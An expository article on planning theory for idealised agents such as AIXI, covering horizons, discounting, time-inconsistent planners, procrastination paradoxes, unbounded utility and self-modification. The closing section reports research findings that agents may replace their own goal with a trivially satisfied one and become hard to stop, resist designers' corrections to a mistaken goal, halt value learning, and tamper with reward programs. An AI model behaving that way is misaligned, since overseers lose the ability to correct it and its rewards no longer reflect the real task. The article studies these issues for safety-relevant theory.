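Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI's design. He notes that if the horizon moves, the best policy may change from one step to the next. One of his suggestions is to let the agent look further ahead as it gets older, since people aged k seldom seem to plan for more than about the next k years. This avoids choosing one number of steps for the agent's whole life. But if the agent at step k counts only what happens up to step 2k, it will always plan to cash the fund at step 2k, so it will never cash it.

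Hutter reached no firm conclusion about how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought it might hardly matter if the horizon was large enough and simple to describe, such as a fixed last step of 2^(2^16), but he also thought it might turn out to be a central problem for planning in general. The fund example shows that when the horizon moves, making it large is not enough to make it harmless.

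### Too few steps to learn

A short horizon also discourages exploration. Suppose the unknown arm is again equally likely to give a reward of 1 every time or 0 every time, but the safe arm now gives 0.9.

Let n be the number of steps left, including the present one. If the agent tries the unknown arm and then uses the better arm for the rest, its expected total is

0.5n + 0.5 × 0.9(n − 1) = 0.95n − 0.45

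If the agent uses only the safe arm for the n remaining steps, it gets 0.9n. A trial changes that total by an average of 0.05n − 0.45, so it is worthwhile only if more than 9 steps remain. The agent loses an average of 0.4 on the first pull and gains an average of 0.05 on each later pull, so it needs eight later pulls to make up the loss.

With a horizon fixed at step 100, the agent will try the unknown arm if it first gets the chance at step 91 or earlier. With a moving horizon of nine steps, the agent never has a reason to try the arm. Over 1,000 pulls it gets 900, whereas trying the unknown arm first would have given it about 950 on average.

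This agent sticks to its plan to use the safe arm. Its belief about the unknown arm stays at one half because it never makes the observation that would change it.

If the safe arm pays s, the agent needs more than s/(1 − s) steps:

| Safe arm pays | Steps needed for a trial |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | more than 1.5 |
| 0.9 | more than 9 |
| 0.99 | more than 99 |
| 0.999 | more than 999 |

Therefore, no moving horizon is long enough for every safe arm. Hutter makes the same point about tasks in general. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

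### Weights that fall with time

A horizon gives full weight to every step before the cut-off and none to any step after it. *Discounting* is more general. The agent multiplies each reward by a weight, which usually falls as the reward gets further away, and adds up the results. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. With a horizon fixed at step m, d(k, t) is 1 for t up to m and 0 afterwards. With a moving horizon, it is 1 if t is close enough to k and 0 otherwise.

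The most common form of discounting is *geometric*, which multiplies the weight by the same number γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay. One justification is that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Geometric discounting has no last step, but it still limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. If γ is 0.95, the first 14 steps contain just over half of the weight, and the first 90 contain 99%.

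The same rule for exploration applies, with n replaced by the total weight of the present and all later steps, where the present step has a weight of 1. For geometric discounting this total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. An agent with this discount will try the unknown arm if the safe arm yields 0.9. If the safe arm yields 0.96, the total would have to exceed 24, so the agent will never try the unknown arm, however long it runs. Hutter cites a general result for bandit problems that, for any γ below 1, the best policy may settle permanently on the worse arm.

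Discounting can also make an agent change its mind. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 to the present step and one half to every later step. It can take 10 at step 5 or wait for 15 at step 6.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 10 at step 5 | Value of 15 at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Step 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

At each of the first four steps, the agent plans to wait, but at step 5 it takes the 10. It has learned nothing new about the two rewards, and the only change is that the 10 is now immediate.

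People make similar choices. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 study in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Economists often describe such behaviour with *hyperbolic* discounting, which weights a reward n steps away by 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means less patience. If κ is 1, the agent in the example values the two rewards at 2 and 2.5 when it is at step 1, but at 10 and 7.5 when it reaches step 5, so it also reverses its choice.

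### Which weights keep the plan stable?

Lattimore and Hutter found exactly which weights avoid such reversals. They allowed the agent to use a different list of weights at each step, and required its plan to remain the best one in every possible environment. This holds if and only if, for each step k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, the later weights must be the original ones, all multiplied by the same positive number.

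This is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every remaining plan by that number, so the best plan is still the best.

No weaker condition is enough, because if the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes, someone could offer the agent a choice between rewards at those steps, sized so that the change reverses the agent's preference. In the example, the agent at step 1 gives equal weight to steps 5 and 6, but at step 5 it gives step 5 twice as much weight as step 6. It will therefore change its mind whenever the later reward is larger than the earlier one but less than twice as large. The example used rewards of 10 at step 5 and 15 at step 6, but 10 and 11 would also have worked.

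A horizon that ends at a fixed step meets the condition, because the weights of the remaining steps never change. A horizon that always ends two steps ahead doesn't meet it, because step 4 has weight zero at step 1 but weight one at step 2, and no multiplier can turn zero into one.

Among discounting rules that depend only on the delay before a reward, only geometric discounting is consistent. After one time step, each future reward is one step closer and takes the weight for that shorter delay. The rule is consistent only if this change multiplies every reward's weight by the same factor, which requires each weight to be the same fraction of the one before it. The economist Robert Strotz had already proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). His example is someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958.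 The person will keep to that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is the same then as it was in 1956.

The alternative is to attach the weights to dates, so that a reward at a given step always has the same weight. Strotz gives the example of a person looking forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. The weight she gives it need not change as the date approaches if she cares about the date because it is her birthday, but it will probably rise if she cares only about how soon it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses weights attached to dates, and such weights can follow any pattern without making the agent inconsistent.

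Hutter uses this freedom to build an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older without changing its mind. The weight of step t is 1/(t(t + 1)). At step k, half of the remaining weight lies in the next k steps, and the total remaining weight is k + 1 times the weight of the present step. This ratio exceeds 9 from step 9 onwards, so if the safe arm pays 0.9, trying the unknown arm from then on is better than never trying it. The agent does best to wait until step 16 or 17, which score equally, and it then carries out the trial. Because the ratio grows without limit, a better safe arm would delay the trial but not prevent it.

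A consistent agent can still be impatient. With these weights, cashing the fund at step t is worth t/(t(t + 1)) = 1/(t + 1), so the agent cashes it at step 1 for a payment of 1. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.92, it would wait until step 12.

Small departures from the condition cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss by how much worse the agent's actual behaviour is than its original plan, judged by its original weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, plus the total change from the first step to the last one that matters. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a geometric discount far enough ahead. If γ is 0.9 and the agent counts only 50 steps at a time, the loss is at most about 0.09, when the largest possible total is about 9. The bound gives no useful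 limit for a moving horizon with equal weights, because every step raises a weight from 0 to 1.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

An agent stuck with inconsistent weights can plan in three well-known ways. We can see how they differ by adding a third option to the earlier example, so that the agent can take 6 at step 4, 10 at step 5 or 15 at step 6. The present step still has a weight of 1, and every later step has a weight of one half.

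A *naive* planner uses nested maximisation with its present weights and assumes that its later self will use them too. At step 4 it values the options at 6, 5 and 7.5, so it waits for the 15, but at step 5 it takes the 10. Strotz calls such a planner a spendthrift. The objection is that the plan depends on a false prediction, which the agent could have corrected by considering how its weights will change. The agent loses 5 through this mistake here, and loses everything in the fund case.

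A *sophisticated* planner predicts each later choice using the weights it will have at the time. It foresees taking the 10 at step 5, so it treats the 15 as unavailable. At step 4, waiting a step for the 10 is worth only 5 to it, so it takes the 6 available now. Strotz called this approach consistent planning, which he described as finding the best plan among those the agent will actually follow.

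The naive planner does better than the sophisticated one in this case, but it can do worse when the agent has a cost to pay. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter on behavioural economics, gives the example of a library fine of 10 now, 15 next week or 25 the week after. With the same weights, these feel like losses of 10, 7.5 and 12.5, so the naive planner decides to pay next week. A week later, paying 15 immediately feels worse than paying 25 the following week, so it delays again. The sophisticated planner foresees this and pays 10 at once.

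| Planner | Rewards of 6, 10 and 15 | Fines of 10, 15 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gets 10 | Pays 25 |
| Sophisticated | Gets 6 | Pays 10 |
| Resolute | Gets 15 | Pays 15 |

Lattimore and Hutter use an example like this one to prove that no choice of weights makes nested maximisation reproduce sophisticated planning in general. Suppose the reward at step 5 falls from 10 to 7. The later self would then prefer to wait, because 15 a step later is worth 7.5 to it. The sophisticated planner can now rely on getting the 15, so at step 4 it refuses the 6. Reducing the reward at step 5 has made waiting at step 4 more attractive. This cannot happen in nested maximisation, because the value of waiting depends on the best later option and cannot rise when one of those options gets worse.

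One approach is to treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy that no player would want to depart from alone. Under its assumptions, at least one such policy always exists, but there may be several with very different results. If the sophisticated owner of the fund looks two steps ahead, there are three such policies. It can plan to cash the fund at step 1, 2 or 3, and to try again every three steps if it somehow misses its chance. The agent has no reason to depart from any of these plans, because it prefers to wait when a later planned date is within its horizon and to cash the fund when none is.

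If the fund must close on some distant date, working backwards selects one of the three plans, but the choice depends on the exact closing date, which makes little sense. A fund that closes at step 100 is cashed at step 1, one that closes at step 101 at step 2, and one that closes at step 102 at step 3. Lattimore and Hutter consider the lack of a unique answer another reason to avoid inconsistent weights. A sophisticated planner must also know exactly what its later weights will be.

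If the agent can bind itself in advance, it can avoid most of these difficulties. In the example with three rewards, the sophisticated planner expects at step 1 to take the 6, which is worth 3 to it then. The 15 is worth 7.5, so it would give up as much as 4.5 immediately to make sure it waits for the 15. A naive planner would give up nothing, because it already expects to wait. Strotz gives the example of savings clubs with low interest rates, and admits that he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also give something up to keep their options open.

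A *resolute* planner chooses the plan that is best by its original weights and keeps to it, even though nothing forces it to. It waits until step 6 and gets 15. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

Strotz had already made the main objection to resolute choice, arguing that an agent shouldn't follow a plan just because it was once the best one. At step 5, the agent values the payoff of 10 at 10 and the payoff of 15 at 7.5, and it can take either. The economist Peter Hammond later defended a more general principle that also counts against resolute choice, which is that a rational choice should depend only on the consequences still available.

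The best reply is that a resolute planner does better than a sophisticated one, judged from every step. At step 4, the resolute plan is worth 7.5 and the sophisticated one 6. At step 5, the resolute planner still has 15 to come, whereas the sophisticated planner has already taken its 6 and has nothing more to come. So even the later self that would rather take the 10 has reason to be glad that the agent is resolute. This shows that it is good to be an agent that keeps to its plans, but it is less clear that it gives the agent a reason to refuse the 10 when the time comes.

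Strotz doubted that there was a neutral standard for settling such conflicts. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn, each with his own view of how much the others should get. If the person is resolute, the first brother decides for all of them, and his view may be a poor one. For example, a resolute agent that owns the fund and looks two steps ahead decides at step 1 to cash it at step 3. It keeps to that plan and gets 3, whereas an agent with its horizon fixed at step 10 would get 10.

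## What goes wrong when there is no last step?

An agent with no horizon has no reason to sacrifice everything after a particular date. But nested maximisation works backwards from the last step, so it cannot start without one. Some problems then have no best policy. In others, an agent can choose an action that looks best each time and still end up with the worst possible result.

### When every delay is an improvement

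*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can press a button once. Pressing it at step t yields 1 − 1/t, as in Hutter's example with a moving horizon, so the agent gets 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Pressing one step later always yields more, but never pressing yields 0, so there is no best policy.

The moving horizon caused trouble because the agent's ranking of histories changed from one step to the next. Here the ranking never changes, and all four conditions for step-by-step planning hold. These conditions ensure that the later self will carry out the best plan if there is one, but in this case no plan is best.

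Let V(t) be the value of reaching step t without having pressed the button. The agent can press or wait, so

V(t) = max(1 − 1/t, V(t + 1))

This equation gives V a definite value at every step if there is a last step. When there is no last step, V(t) = 1 for every t satisfies it, but so does any larger constant. The natural choice is 1, since policies can come as close to it as we like. But if the agent uses that value, waiting always scores 1 and pressing always scores less, so it waits forever and gets 0.

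The agent could settle for nearly the best result. If it presses as soon as the payoff is within 0.01 of the limit, it presses at step 100. But the margin is arbitrary, since a margin half as large would give it 0.995 at step 200. This approach fails for the undiscounted fund, which pays t at step t, because its payoffs grow without limit.

### The procrastination paradox

A different problem arises when a best policy does exist. Suppose that utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. Pressing at step 1 is then a best policy, and so is pressing at any other step. In the procrastination paradox, a separate agent acts at each step, and each agent relies on the next one's proofs. An agent can reason as follows:

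1. We all follow the same rule. If I can prove that a later agent will press the button, I leave it alone, and otherwise I press it.
2. The next agent will therefore leave the button alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
4. So either the next agent or a later one will press the button.
5. I have now proved that a later agent will press the button, so I leave it alone.

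Every agent can reason in this way. Nobody presses the button, although each agent has a proof that somebody will.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 5 follows from lines 1 and 4. The error is in line 3, which cannot be true for every agent in an endless chain. If there were a last agent, it could not prove that a later agent would press, so it would press the button itself, and the agents before it would be right to rely on it. In an endless chain, each proof depends on the next agent's proof, and none depends on an actual press. A comment on a forum post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, compares this to an induction with no base case.

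*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the fault precise. If every theory in an infinite series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound (that everything it proves is true), then the theories can describe only number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. In such a system, "somebody presses the button at step n" can be true because n is an extra number, a step no agent will ever reach. The theories can therefore be consistent (free of contradiction) and still be wrong about the steps that actually occur. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs a series without this fault, but each of its theories proves only that the next is consistent, which is too weak to support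 line 3.

An agent that uses nested maximisation instead of proofs can fail in the same way. Pressing now scores 1. Waiting also scores 1, because the agent assumes that its later self will do whatever is best. The actions tie at every step, so an agent that settles ties by waiting will wait forever. Comparing complete policies avoids the mistake, since pressing at step 1 is worth 1 and always waiting is worth 0. The proof that the two methods agree worked backwards from a last step. When there is no last step, a series of actions that each have the highest score need not form a best policy.

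Any doubt that the agent will press later breaks the tie in favor of pressing now. If it is 99.9% confident, waiting scores 0.999 and pressing now scores 1. But *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, another forum post, warns that doubt may not be enough when waiting has some benefit of its own. Its example is an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. The method doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no computation can settle, such as whether someone who keeps putting off a task will ever do it. The agent could therefore keep procrastinating forever while always expecting to stop.

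### The version with a reflective oracle

Using probabilities does not remove the paradox, even if they come from a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about machines that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists.

The post on reflective oracles uses two machines for each step i. Machine Aᵢ prints 1 if the agent at step i presses the button. Machine Bᵢ is meant to print 1 if that agent or a later one presses it, so it prints 1 if either Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ prints 1. The agent at step i must press the button if Bᵢ₊₁ prints 1 with probability below 1. Otherwise it may press or not press.

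Suppose some machine Bᵢ had a probability below 1 of printing 1. Bᵢ₊₁ is no more likely to print 1 than Bᵢ, so its probability would also be below 1. The agent at step i would then have to press the button, which would make Bᵢ certain to print 1. This contradicts the assumption, so every B machine must be certain to print 1. But then no agent has to press the button, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none does.

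The oracle correctly reports what the machines print. A machine that checked the steps one by one would run forever if nobody pressed the button. With the oracle, each B machine can instead take its answer from the next. Each one prints 1 because the next one does, whether or not anyone presses the button.

### Making the far future matter less

The main fix is to require a *continuous* utility function. As a history gets longer, the gap between the highest and lowest utilities it could still end up with must shrink towards zero. Neither button's utility function is continuous. After a million steps without a press, the final utility could still be 0, or it could be 1 or very close to 1.

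Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy always exists if utility is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations. In outline, the proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies must share a first action. Infinitely many of those must also match at the second step, and so on. The shared actions make up a single policy, which matches some nearly best policy for as many steps as we like. If the steps after that hardly matter, its value must equal the limit.

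The first button shows why continuity is necessary. The policies "press at step 2", "press at step 3" and so on have values that approach 1. At any given step, all but finitely many of these policies wait, so they converge to the policy of always waiting, which is worth 0.

Discounting is the usual way to make utility continuous. Suppose the agent owns the fund worth t at step t and multiplies the payment by 0.9 for every step of delay. A payment at step t is then worth t × 0.9^(t − 1) at step 1.

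| Step at which the agent cashes the fund | Payment | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.28 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.87 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.70 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.29 |

Waiting from step t to step t + 1 multiplies the value by 0.9 × (t + 1)/t. This factor is above 1 before step 9, exactly 1 at step 9 and below 1 afterwards, so cashing the fund at step 9 is as good as cashing it at step 10. The tie does no harm here, because cashing the fund is strictly better than waiting at step 10, so an agent that waits at step 9 will cash it then. With the same discount, the agent presses the first button at step 4 and the second button at step 1.

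Discounting works only if it shrinks the payoff faster than the payoff grows. If the fund grew by 12% at each step, its discounted value would still rise by 0.8% a step, and the agent would never cash it in. For agents that use reflective oracles, the forum post suggests continuity as a fix but does not prove that it works.

### Is the cost of the repair real?

An agent with a continuous utility function can't value all times equally. With a discount of 0.9, one benefit at step 1 outweighs 37,000 equal benefits at step 101. A milder discount of 0.999 delays the effect, and the agent cashes the fund at step 999 or 1,000. But every continuous utility function treats what happens after some date as almost irrelevant, and the theory doesn't specify that date. A commenter on the post about reflective oracles asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some number of steps and then died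 could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who thinks it couldn't has to reject continuous utility functions.

One defence of the repair is that a computer can calculate only continuous utility functions. A program that calculates the utility of an endless history must stop after reading a finite part of it, so the rest can't make much difference to the answer. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives the example of a button, where the utility is 10 if someone ever presses it and −10 if nobody does. A program can search the history for a press, but if there is none, the search never ends. It is hard to see how an agent could act on a utility it cannot calculate.

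The post nevertheless argues that such preferences may be legitimate, because an agent doesn't need to evaluate complete histories as long as it can estimate the value of events and revise its estimates over time. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, and probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on that it will press at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After three steps without a press, the probability that it will ever press has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility to about −7.8. These estimates are easy to calculate, and they give the agent a reason to press at once and get a utility of 10.

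The estimates are not always so easy. In an example from a review published with the post, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down at step n if the program halts after n steps. We can simulate any finite number of steps, but no algorithm can calculate the chance that the button ever goes down, because that is the chance that a random program halts. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions of this kind.

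One commenter on the post about reflective oracles thinks endless problems are too unlikely to worry about, especially since so many methods of reasoning fail on them. The best reply in that discussion is that people immediately see that somebody has to press the button, so a theory that allows everyone to wait misses something about good reasoning.

The drawback seems real to me for anyone who values all times equally, but rejecting continuity doesn't solve every problem. If pressing the button at time t has utility 1 − 1/t, there is no best time to press it, however the agent represents its preferences.

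### Unbounded utility

Without a last step, the averages in the calculation can also fail to exist. With a fixed horizon and finitely many possible observations, there are only finitely many histories, so utility has a highest and a lowest value. Over an endless history it may have neither. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that this is fatal for an agent with a prior like AIXI's. His theorem has three assumptions:

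- The prior gives a positive weight to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a lower limit on that weight from a description of the environment.
- Utility depends only on what the agent observes.
- For any number, however large, a program can find a finite string of observations that guarantees at least that much utility.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every computable policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

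We can see why by considering environments that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far and then produce observations worth at least 2^n. A program for such an environment has to specify n, which takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits in the kind of code AIXI uses, so its weight falls roughly as 1/n². For n = 1,000, specifying n divides the weight by about a million, but the utility is more than 10^300. The product of weight and utility grows without limit as n increases, so the sum does not converge. De Blanc's proof uses numbers that grow even faster, so it also covers priors whose weights fall much more steeply.

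Neither learning nor a better policy helps. Updating never lowers the weights of these environments, because they are consistent with everything the agent has seen. They also contribute the same terms to every policy's expected utility, because the agent's actions don't affect them.

De Blanc considers several ways out. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, which always has a finite average. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved that, among computable utility functions, only bounded ones have this property. Another way out is to leave some computable environments out of the prior. The agent could also use a utility function that no program can calculate, since some of these have finite averages even though they are unbounded.

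The remaining option is to let utility depend on more than observations. De Blanc thinks the assumption that it depends only on observations is perhaps his most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. His theorem doesn't apply without this assumption, but the averages may still fail to exist.

A bounded utility function guarantees that each policy has a value, but not that any policy is best. For example, no policy is best for the button that yields 1 − 1/t.

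### Histories that may end

An agent with no fixed last step may still believe that its history could end. Because some programs in AIXI's prior stop printing observations, the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than one. For example, if the two possible observations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is assigned to neither.

Many researchers treat the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent receives nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. On this reading, the programs have failed to predict what comes next, and the agent does not know how to divide the missing 0.2 among the possible futures. The agent then scores each policy using the division that is worst for that policy. A third approach, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores programs that make no prediction and rescales the weights of the others.

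The best action can depend on the reading. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields a reward of 2, but half the time the history breaks off before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
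| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

Action 2 is better under the ignorance reading because the lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so even the worst future yields 1 at every later step. If the lowest possible reward were 0, the worst future would yield nothing, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when the lowest possible reward is 0.

When rewards are negative, death again differs from a future that the agent must assume to be as bad as possible. An agent that expects −1 at every step would welcome death, because death stops the losses, but it would have no reason to welcome that future.

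Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also find that the values under their own reading are easier to approximate by computer. But they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

A real risk of death can take the place of a discount. If an agent has a known 10% chance of dying between one step and the next, and so losing the fund, it cashes the fund at step 9 or 10 even when it values all times equally.

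This no longer works if the agent has to learn how large the risk is. Suppose it starts by treating every possible survival rate as equally likely. If it is still alive at step k, it updates to a probability of k/(k + 1) of surviving to the next step, when the fund will be worth (k + 1)/k times as much. The two factors cancel, so waiting is always as good as cashing the fund, and an agent that settles ties by waiting will never cash it.

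## What if the agent can change its own goals or decision rule?

An agent with a sound horizon can still plan badly if one of its actions changes its own later policy, beliefs or utility function. Such an action is called *self-modification*. For example, a program might edit its own code, or a Mars rover might damage its computer by driving into a rock. Nested maximisation assumes that the later self will maximise the present utility function, but an agent that can replace this function can make that assumption false.

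### Choosing the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives every action two parts. The first affects the world, as before, and the second selects the policy the agent will use from the next step onwards. The agent can stay as it is by selecting its current policy. In another version of the model, the second part selects a utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function.

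Changing the goal can alter behaviour as much as changing the policy directly. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function will follow the policy.

Learning doesn't count as self-modification. A policy already gives an action for every history, so an agent that acts differently after new evidence is still following the same policy.

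The agent in the model can make any change at any step, and it knows exactly what each change will do. The first assumption is deliberately exaggerated, because an agent that avoids harmful changes when every change is possible will also avoid them when it has fewer options. The second is a real limitation, since an agent would normally have to learn what a change to its program would do.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for winning. It discovers that it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates possible futures.

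### Three ways to score the future

Write u for the agent's present utility function, which gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and π for its present policy. The agent is considering an action a that would replace them with u′ and π′. Let V[u, π](h) be the expected total of later utilities according to u if policy π controls the agent from history h onwards, with geometric discounting by a factor γ. For a single change of this kind, the three scores are:

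Hedonistic: Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) · (u′(hao) + γ · V[u′, π](hao))

Ignorant: Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) · (u(hao) + γ · V[u, π](hao))

Realistic: Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) · (u(hao) + γ · V[u, π′](hao))

A *hedonistic* agent evaluates the future using the utility function it will have later. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and predicts its actions as if its policy will stay the same. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how it would act under the new policy.

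Nested maximisation is an ignorant method in this sense, because it computes its inner maxima without accounting for changes the agent has made to itself. Everitt and colleagues expect the same of most agents that, like AIXI, are designed on the assumption that their actions cannot affect them.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 0.7 per step under its present goal. It could adopt a new goal that is fully satisfied whatever happens. It would then stop working for the old goal and get only 0.2 per step as measured by the old goal. If γ is 0.9, a constant utility of 1 per step has a total value of 10.

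| Agent | Score for adopting the new goal | Score for keeping the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 7 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | 2.5 | 7 |

The hedonistic agent adopts the new goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses. The realistic agent scores adopting the goal at 0.7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5, because the new goal affects its actions only from the next step.

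The hedonistic result holds for every environment. No policy can score more than 1/(1 − γ), and an agent reaches that score by always selecting the utility function that equals 1 everywhere. Correctly predicting its later conduct wouldn't prevent this, because a hedonistic agent would still be fully satisfied with that conduct. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction, which could make it hard to stop.

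The ignorant agent has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so, because two policies that differ only in one self-modification always have the same ignorant value. It might therefore damage itself by accident. In the example, an unlucky choice between equally scored policies would leave it 4.5 worse off by its own goal.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

The main theorem is that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, provided three conditions hold. The agent's first policy must maximise the realistic score. Its utility function must be *modification-independent*, meaning that it gives the same value to two histories that differ only in how the agent has modified itself. The agent's beliefs about the next observation must ignore self-modification in the same way. Then, at every step the agent reaches, the policy in control chooses an action that is as good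 by the original utility function as the one the first policy would have chosen.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to select its next policy. If that policy would act badly after some possible observation, the agent could instead take the same action in the world and select its first policy. This would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, the alternative has a strictly higher score, so an agent that maximises the score will never select the bad policy.

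For example, suppose a new policy matches the first one except after a red observation, where it loses 0.5. If red has a probability of 0.1 and γ is 0.9, selecting the new policy lowers the score by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. A perfect maximiser would reject it, however small the difference.

One of the four conditions for step-by-step planning was a constant utility function. Here the agent can replace the function, but the theorem shows that it will keep acting as if it still had the original. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, as long as its actions remain equally good.

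The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own policy leads to. On other histories, called *off-policy*, a later policy may act badly, but this can't affect what the agent actually does.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will not modify itself. But an ignorant agent with this rule would not modify itself either, because it sees every change as a tie. The later theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it shows that the realistic score itself prevents harmful changes.

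Without modification-independence, a realistic agent may choose to change its goal. Suppose an outsider can read the agent's code and will reward it for adopting the new goal, and this reward raises the yield from adopting it, measured by the old goal, from 0.2 to 0.8 a step. Adopting then scores 0.7 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.9, and a realistic agent accepts. It still judges the change by its old goal, but the change is no longer harmless to its later conduct, because the outsider rewards it for having the new goal.

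Keeping the original goal isn't always desirable, either. Everitt and colleagues list three drawbacks of realistic agents:

- If the designers made a mistake in the original goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent will prefer to stop the learning.
- If the agent has a rule that makes it explore at some cost to expected utility, it may remove the rule.

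The theorem also leaves open other ways to cheat. A realistic chess agent will not replace its utility function, but it might still alter the chess program so that it receives rewards without winning.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem applies to agents that maximise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to agents that fall slightly short. They study four kinds of imperfection:

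- The agent doesn't always choose the best action, but its choice at the start scores within a small amount ε of the best.
- Its utility function is slightly wrong.
- Its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future too steeply.

Only the first kind allows losses to grow exponentially. At step t, the agent's expected loss over the rest of its future can be as large as ε/γ^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

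Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The agent will accept a next policy that loses 0.0111, because that loss is one step away and counts as only 0.01 now. The next policy can in turn select one that loses 0.0123, and so on. The permitted loss grows to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, all that the agent could still have gained.

In a world where one action always yields 1 and another always yields 0, the worst case is that the agent follows a series of policies that choose correctly for 66 steps and wrongly forever after, so it gets nothing from step 67 on. Discounted to step 1, the loss is 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent's first choice is within its margin of error.

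Steeper discounting makes the decline faster:

| γ | Largest possible total | Step by which an error of 0.01 can grow to a total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

The bound is an average over observations, so the agent can do badly much sooner in an individual history. An agent with γ = 0.9 might choose a policy that fails permanently after an observation that has probability 0.001. If that observation comes at the first step, the agent loses 9, but the expected loss at the start is only 0.009.

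The other imperfections do not grow, because the agent still maximises perfectly by its own standards. If its utility function is slightly wrong, the 2016 theorem applies to the wrong function. The agent makes mistakes at every step, but every later policy is as good by that function as the first one was.

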